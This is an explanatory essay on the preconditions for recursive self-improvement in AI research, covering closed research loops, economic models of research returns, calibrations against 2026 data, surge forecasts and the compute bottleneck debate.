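# Preconditions for recursive self-improvement in AI research

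## What it means for AI research to run in a closed loop

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time, but it now describes, at least in part, how the leading AI companies work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes the current division of labour. AI systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Institute calls this delegation "AI R&D automation". It notes that many people reserve the name RSI for the endpoint, where the process needs no human intervention, and that progress towards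 that endpoint could slow down as well as speed up.

### One development cycle

Each cycle produces a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training, in which an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the model does better on examples or tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both take computing power, or "compute".

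A research cycle starts with a question, such as whether a different way of adjusting the parameters would make training cheaper, or why the last model fails at long tasks. Someone then writes the code, which can mean changing a few lines or building new infrastructure to spread the work over thousands of chips. Testing every idea at full scale would cost too much, so the team first trains small models with and without the change and compares them. The results are hard to interpret because a gain may come from chance, a bug, or an effect that vanishes in larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

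Ideas that survive go into the next full-size model. The team gathers, filters and sometimes generates the training data, settles the design and starts the final training run, which can occupy a large part of the company's chips for weeks or months. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. The team turns it into one through post-training, a further round of training on chosen examples and graded tasks. The developer then tests the model's capabilities, checks for dangerous behaviour and decides whether to release it. Inside the company, researchers use the new model in the next cycle.

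In a closed loop, an AI model usually works as an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone runs it once. An agent looks at the state of its task, picks an action such as running a program, looks at the result, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. The survey calls everything around the model that makes this possible, from its instructions to the code that schedules its work, the "harness".

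The cycle uses compute in three places. Training compute goes into the model that the developer will release or use. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas beforehand. Inference compute runs finished models, including those that work as researchers. Much of what research produces is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency helps a laboratory as much as doubling the chips in its training run.

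In a closed loop, AI does every step of this cycle, from choosing the question to training and checking the next model. There are stages on the way to this, and Chen and colleagues classify systems by who validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, automatic checks such as software tests validate the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. The loop is closed when the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe systems with a human on the loop.

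This scale shows who checks an improvement against a goal but not who sets the goal, which is an acknowledged limitation. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why that matters. Agents carried out most of the steps in studying an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, tested their ideas and shared findings with one another. But people set the direction of the research by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric.

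*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a system of agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A closed loop therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. The "self" in "self-improvement" is misleading, because the system that improves is closer to a laboratory.

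### From Good to the definitions of 2026

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit its popularity, and plausibly its origin, to writings of 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

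Yudkowsky was more precise than Good about which improvements count. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his definition as requiring growth in the system's *capacity to improve*, not just better performance at a task. A system that gets better at AI research carries that gain into every later round of research, whereas a chess program that learns to play better chess is no better at writing chess programs. In 2008 Yudkowsky contrasted this with evolution and human engineering, which had produced better and better products while natural selection and the human brain, which did the improving, stayed much the same. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the conclusion that one system could quickly outpace the rest of the world in this way, and their exchange fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

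By 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) had at least three meanings. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use it for *any* feedback in which models' capabilities help to improve models. In that sense RSI has been under way for years. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and write that Anthropic has not reached that point. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, also defines it by the absence of human guidance. The most demanding meaning, which METR attributes to Lambert, requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, where the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

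The different meanings of RSI are easy to confuse. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, defines RSI as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and in the same sentence places the world in its early-to-middle stages. The evidence offered is that AI had sped up progress at one company, where staff still directed the work. This establishes feedback, but not autonomy or runaway acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping RSI as a technical term and asking when an acceleration would sustain itself.

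### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up four claims, none of which guarantees the next: that AI assists research, that AI could do all of it, that progress is faster than before, and that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

AI can help with much of AI research without being able to do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents built on recent frontier models had to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, and their best effort reached 15% of the human technique's gains. This is an early result about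 a single technique, so it is a poor guide to how far AI is from doing the whole job. But it shows that models can fall short even when they already handle much of the software engineering in AI research.

AI that can do all of the research would not necessarily speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point where AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company at that point might still employ people because of regulation or slow organisational change. If it replaced each researcher with an equally good and equally expensive AI system, and kept the same chips for experiments, progress would continue at the same pace. Faster progress requires researchers who are better, cheaper or more numerous, and enough chips and other resources for them to work with.

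Faster progress is also different from progress that keeps getting faster. A company can speed up by buying more chips, and AI assistance can bring a one-off gain that moves research from one steady pace to a faster one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is the plausible cause of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Such a doubling is large, but it doesn't show that another will follow. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is explicitly conditional on the acceleration compounding.

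AI research can slow down even when the loop is completely closed and each generation of AI is better than the last. Suppose a laboratory has no human staff and a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. Its AI researchers achieve the first doubling in a year. If each further doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, because the easiest ideas have been used up, the second takes two years, the third four, and the fourth eight. If each doubling needed only one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals would instead shrink from a year to nine months, then to about seven months.

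AI research can also accelerate before it is fully automated. Favaro and Clark think the most likely near future is one in which people still choose directions and judge results while the efficiency gains compound.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good's argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being.
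2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth requires a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers identifies in *The Singularity* (2010). In his reconstruction, if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. For the series to continue, though, each machine must be a better designer than the one before it. Chalmers calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

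Chalmers considered this the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. It fails if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers' example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, but the compounded gains raise intelligence only about 21% above its starting point.

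Proportionality also doesn't determine how long each generation takes to build. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last and takes a year, capability grows by a steady 10% a year. If each generation takes twice as long as the one before, the annual growth rate falls toward zero. A runaway requires each generation to take less time than the last, which Chalmers treats as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". Yudkowsky gave a short version of it in 1996, in an article later marked obsolete. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level if physics allowed it. This result requires everything in the design cycle, including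 chip manufacturing, to speed up along with the designers.

The argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any capacity if increasing that capacity proportionately increases the ability to create systems that have it, and programming is a plausible candidate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers has made models strong at code, but that this does not mean they are gaining the other skills they would need to improve themselves. This objection is compatible with Good's logic, but it is a reason to doubt that programming skill is the capacity that feeds back.

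Chalmers' conclusion also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war or a decision to halt. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity, but says the difference hardly matters for the philosophical argument. It matters a good deal in a working laboratory, where a model may have excellent ideas for its successor but no chips to test them on.

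A loop that closes, speeds up and keeps speeding up therefore requires more than a machine that can design a better machine. Gains from research have to compound faster than new ideas become harder to find. Automated researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the final training run must not take so long, or need so many more chips, that it holds back the whole loop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, identify both as constraints that could slow progress. The researchers also need tools, training data, and tests that can tell a real improvement from a false one. They need a memory of what earlier projects tried and why it failed, including what nobody wrote down. Large numbers of agents and people also have to work at the same time without repeating one another's work or waiting for one another's decisions.

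## When research gains compound and when they fade

Economists can quantify the kind of feedback that Chalmers' proportionality thesis assumes. For three decades they have studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Cunningham and colleagues extend one of the field's standard equations to AI and derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that continues without growth in outside inputs.

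### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. For AI, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Then:

yearly improvement in A = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant θ (theta) only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, given that people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.5 times as much improvement. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the technology advances.

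Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29%. A laboratory can make up for this by hiring, as most industries have done. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

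The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity, the percentage change in new improvements when existing efficiency rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. A positive elasticity means that earlier discoveries help with later ones, but growth speeds up by itself only if the elasticity is above one. This is because the growth rate is yearly improvement divided by existing efficiency. If efficiency doubles, yearly improvement has to more than double for the growth rate to rise. If yearly improvement becomes only 1.5 times as large, the laboratory is improving faster in absolute terms, but its growth rate has fallen by a quarter.

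### Adding AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do some of the research, which gives efficiency a second route to new discoveries. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model finds more improvements. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities. If 1% more efficiency makes a model 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises discoveries by 0.3%, the route contributes 0.6. The total elasticity of new discoveries to existing efficiency is then:

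total elasticity = (1 − β) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discoveries)

With a β of 0.5, the total in this example is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If each 1% increase in capability raised discoveries by only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow.

Above one, the growth rate rises with every gain in efficiency. At exactly one, it stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. Below one, the growth rate falls, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out".

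Small differences in the total elasticity, E, around the threshold add up over successive doublings of efficiency, A. If E stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 10 years |
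| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

At 0.8, progress fades, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years. At 1.2, the intervals shrink from 6 months to 5.2, then 4.5, and so on. Because each interval is 0.87 times the last, even infinitely many of them add up to only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency reaches infinity in a little under four years.

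No real system could follow that curve to its end, because the hundredth doubling would take about 17 seconds, which is too short for an experiment or a training run. Software also has limits. As Davidson and Houlden note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), no program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. The example reaches infinity only because it holds the elasticity constant forever, and in practice the elasticity would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. Their own condition tests whether progress is sustaining its own acceleration at a given moment, so it can hold one year and fail the next.

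### How quickly ideas run out

Whether gains compound or fade depends largely on the ratio of λ to β. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or *r*, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the research effort, the total elasticity is (1 − β) + λ. This exceeds one exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when *r* is above one. The fully automated laboratory in the previous section, where each doubling took four times as much research as the last, had an *r* of 0.5. When each doubling took one and a half times as much, *r* was about 1.7.

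The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. This is exact only if both have grown at a steady rate for a long time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this method with ones that fit Jones's whole equation to past inputs and results and allow for chance.

Erdil and colleagues got their best data from computer chess. Volunteers have been improving the open-source chess program Stockfish for years, testing proposed changes on a shared platform. The researchers used the number of tests per day as the research input. For the output, they used 255 measurements of the program's playing strength, converting each gain into an equivalent saving in computing power. The best-fit value of *r* was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value of one.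 Dividing the growth rates (55% a year by 23%) would have given 2.4, nearly three times as much. The same fit gave a β of about 0.48, which means that with a constant amount of testing, each doubling of efficiency would take 39% longer than the last.

They had much less data on four other fields, where they knew only an overall rate of improvement, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision between 2012 and 2022. They used the number of authors publishing on each subject as the measure of research input and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions.

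| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability, given that the model is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of research effort. The second assumption is doubtful because counting authors leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, it produced some of the progress credited to people, and *r* is too high. Effort also tends to flow to fields that look promising, which makes it hard to tell whether the effort caused the progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill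 (2025) estimated *r* for language models, vision and reinforcement learning. Their estimates also fall on both sides of one, and they consider their measures of input and output very imperfect.

Eth and Davidson drew heavily on this work when they argued that returns might be high enough for progress to accelerate after AI has automated AI research. Their version of *r* is the number of times "software" doubles when the cumulative amount of thinking put into it doubles. Software here includes everything that improves AI apart from more compute. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers. Unlike plain efficiency, this measure counts gains from making the researchers smarter as well as from running them on less compute.

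Davidson and Houlden derive this version of *r* from the historical data through five adjustments. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also yields a more capable model. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Then they lower it to 3, because in their scenario the compute for experiments no longer grows. They lower it again to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers for discovering new kinds of algorithm. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits.

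They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this figure. The wide range is justified because the median could be above or below one, depending on which adjustments a reader accepts. Leaving out either of the two upward steps would bring the median below one, and leaving out the last deduction would return it to 1.7. It is unclear from history whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

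### The 2026 calibration

AI has not taken over all the research, so a high *r* alone would not show that progress is sustaining itself now. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a condition they could check against current data. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. Jones's λ now applies to this combined effort, and the condition becomes:

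(1 − β) + λ × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β leaves a product of three terms:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term, the returns to research, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year. Research effort, measured by the staff of the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips, has also grown roughly threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.

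The third term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Plotting models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute gives a slope of about 6.5, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. To turn points into proportions, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes the third term 6.5. The choice of unit does not affect the result, because it cancels between the second and third terms.

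Almost no evidence exists for the second term, so they ask how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Gaining one point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency. With returns to research of 1, making the next 15% gain at the same pace requires about 15% more research effort, which the more capable model would have to supply. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

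Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, which Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, engineers reported that Claude quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is a little under 60% of the threshold.

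This comparison illustrates the method, but its results depend heavily on which efficiency estimate is used. The tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates for the whole development process, which range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Tenfold growth would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and with that change alone the loop would already be sustaining itself.

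Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration omits this compute because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their research spending it represents. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23%. The calibration also divides growth rates, a shortcut that gave a result almost three times too high for chess and becomes less reliable if AI has begun to disturb the steady historical trend.

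The figure of 6.5 depends on treating better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, which may fail if some algorithmic gains appear only in larger models. Combining every input into one measure of research effort also requires assuming that research done by AI runs into diminishing returns in the same way as research done by people. This assumption lets Cunningham and colleagues apply decades of data about people to machines, but it could be wrong in either direction.

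The 9% figure relies on staff estimates of their own speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. The 16 points are for one model, while the fourfold gain comes from a survey about another. Making engineers four times as fast also doesn't quadruple a laboratory's research effort, because its supply of chips for experiments stays the same. These problems suggest that the true average was below 9%.

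An average can still hide a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled output over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, so their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calibration also omits two other feedbacks. Revenue pays for more chips, and cheaper inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it has. The second feedback could make the acceleration self-sustaining when the main loop falls slightly short.

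### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, expects very rapid progress in AI but doubts that it will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 15% and 9% imply a gap of less than a factor of two. Naam uses the same model, so the difference must come from its inputs, and the effect of capability on research effort leaves the most room for disagreement.

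Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate that effect, using spending instead of surveys. Older data suggest that making an AI researcher one ECI point smarter is worth as much as running about 15 to 30% more copies of the existing one. How much a laboratory gains from this depends on how much AI researchers matter to its work. If the laboratory spends its budget efficiently, the share of research spending that goes to running them measures how much they matter. With a share of one tenth, an extra point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. The loop would then need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which is the shortfall that Naam describes.

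The one-tenth share is only an illustration, since no laboratory publishes the real figure, but it shows how both claims can follow from one model. In the calibration, AI multiplied research effort by four over those 16 points. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to an increase in research effort of only about 30 to 60%. The smaller increase is more plausible for the period since early 2025, because the fourfold figure counts only how fast the staff work.

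The spending estimate is a weaker guide to the future because the strength of the loop grows in proportion to the share of spending that goes to AI researchers, and OpenAI's report suggests that this share is rising quickly. Going from a tenth to a half would make the loop five times stronger without any improvement in the models. That would be just about enough to meet the condition if the value of an extra point is at the upper end of its range. At the lower end, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would barely meet it. The range comes from two studies of earlier models on different tasks. Naam also calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

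### Why an acceleration may stop

Even if the total elasticity rises above one, it may not stay there. AI is likely to improve some parts of the process much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can lead to a "growth spurt".

Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the compute needed for the second step, the total falls from 100 units to 75. The next two halvings bring it to 62.5 and then to about 56. The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency at most doubles. A 1% gain in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.11% after three halvings. The second step may therefore still be improving at an accelerating rate while overall efficiency barely rises.

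A step can also have its own limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several factors of ten and may have much further to go.

AI is likely to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, because an agent can then try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Timing a kernel takes moments, whereas finding out whether a new model design is better can require training a model. Kernels and similar optimisations are therefore likely places for rapid early gains, though some of them have little room for improvement.

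In an experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and their returns fell much faster than people's did. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of where other agents would stop. They do fit the idea that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then struggle to find more.

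AI could also keep getting better at AI research without a matching gain in anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. If broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace, they could improve at an ordinary pace while research on algorithms accelerates. The acceleration might still spread to broad capabilities later, for instance if the narrow system discovered a much better way to learn from few examples.

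In *RSI Simulator*, a web game that the investment firm Paradigm built on these equations, acceleration also lasts for a while and then stops well short of any physical limit. Its designers chose the numbers for teaching, so the game illustrates the model but adds no evidence for it.

### How large and fast a surge could be

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much progress a surge would produce before it ended. In their scenario, AI has just become able to replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software, and nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks.

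The forecast depends mainly on three quantities. One is how much faster software improves as soon as the new researchers start work. They have 900 times the thinking capacity of the old staff, but the speed-up is smaller because they can't run 900 times as many experiments and they get in one another's way. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers and on a version of Jones's equation mostly fell between 5 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden use a wider range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Another quantity is *r*, which has a median of 1.2.

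The third is the distance to the limits of software. They guess that training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched the way a person learns over a lifetime. They add another factor of ten thousand to ten billion for improvements on the human brain, which learns from little data and has biological constraints. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. As software approaches these limits, the model lowers *r* step by step until progress stops.

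They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. The estimated chance that the surge would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year was about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten was about 20%. The chance of compressing three years into four months was about 40%. These are years of total progress at recent rates, and half of that progress came from additional compute, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year on its own.

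In this forecast's median case, compounding contributes less than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. The model has each doubling of software take 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much faster research goes when the number of AI researchers doubles. The median value of *p* is 0.3. With every quantity at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days, compared with three months before automation, and the second is only about 3% shorter. After about eight doublings, less than three months in, *r* has fallen below one and each doubling starts to take longer than the last. The first year brings about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of total progress, compared with the 32 doublings it would have brought if the initial pace had held.

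In this typical case, nearly all of the surge comes from the sudden arrival of a huge research workforce, and diminishing returns take away more over the year than compounding adds. But the more extreme outcomes depend on compounding. Ten years of progress would fit into one only if returns stayed favourable for a long time and the ceiling were very far away. Davidson and Houlden think this is plausible but unlikely.

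They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, its author agreed that the true uncertainty is far larger than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. On the other hand, the sudden jump at the start is unrealistic, because AI systems that fall short of full automation will already have found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for their successors. A variant in which AI's contribution grows gradually gave the same broad conclusions.

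The forecast also assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments, so that more and faster researchers always help, even when the laboratory's compute does not grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion also requires labour to substitute readily for compute.

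## Computing power for experiments

An automated laboratory would have far more researchers than before, but no more chips to test their ideas on. According to the compute bottleneck argument, that shortage would soon cap the pace of research. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas in AI will work, so researchers have to test them. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments a month, so if thinking cannot replace experiments, most of its automated researchers would spend their time waiting. Progress would then slow, because new ideas become harder to find and each gain takes more experiments than the last.

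*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks researching new model designs, using roughly 2,400 hours of chip time. For about 90% of those weeks, its experiments were running or queueing for chips, and the agent itself was active for the other 10%. With the same experiments, an infinitely fast agent would have finished only about a week sooner. But this was a single project, and a better agent might have needed fewer experiments or worked on something else while it waited.

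Most of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace tests.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If a cost-minimizing laboratory responds by raising its ratio of chips to researchers by 2%, σ is 2. If it raises the ratio by only 0.5%, σ is 0.5. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. With complements, the scarcer input limits output. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

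The usual formula for combining two such inputs is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With K for experiment compute and L for research labour, human or AI, it reads:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma) lies between zero and one and sets how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is exactly one, the formula is undefined and is replaced by its limit, K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of σ, so σ matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

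That is what happens when a laboratory automates its research. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights, that both start at 1, and that compute stays there. If σ is 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times the research effort. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
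|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Any elasticity (σ) below one implies a ceiling, which rises steeply as σ approaches one. With equal weights on compute and labour, the ceiling is about 6 times the original effort when σ is 0.71, 32 times when σ is 0.83, and about 1,000 times when σ is 0.91. Compute and labour could therefore be complements and still allow a very large speed-up.

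Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* considers a laboratory that uses each gain in efficiency to run more AI researchers on the same hardware. If σ is above one, compute does not limit progress in the long run, and progress can run away whenever the returns to research exceed one. If σ is exactly one, the returns multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed one. If σ is below one, a runaway requires ideas to become easier to find as the technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause a runaway without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

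Even the middle case is demanding. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory and use that share as its weight, which leaves labour with a weight of one third. This cuts all their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below one.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

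To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their data had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, the compute used to train each company's models from Epoch AI, and the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

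The baseline estimate treats experiment compute as plain computing power. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. For every 1% fall in the relative price, the ratio of compute to staff rose by about 2.6%. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ, estimated at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to about 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

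The alternative version counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that useful experiments must be near-frontier in size, growing along with the company's largest models. The number of experiments a company can run is then its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the full size, the constant is 1,000. The estimate of σ in this version falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but with a standard error of 0.18 the result is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

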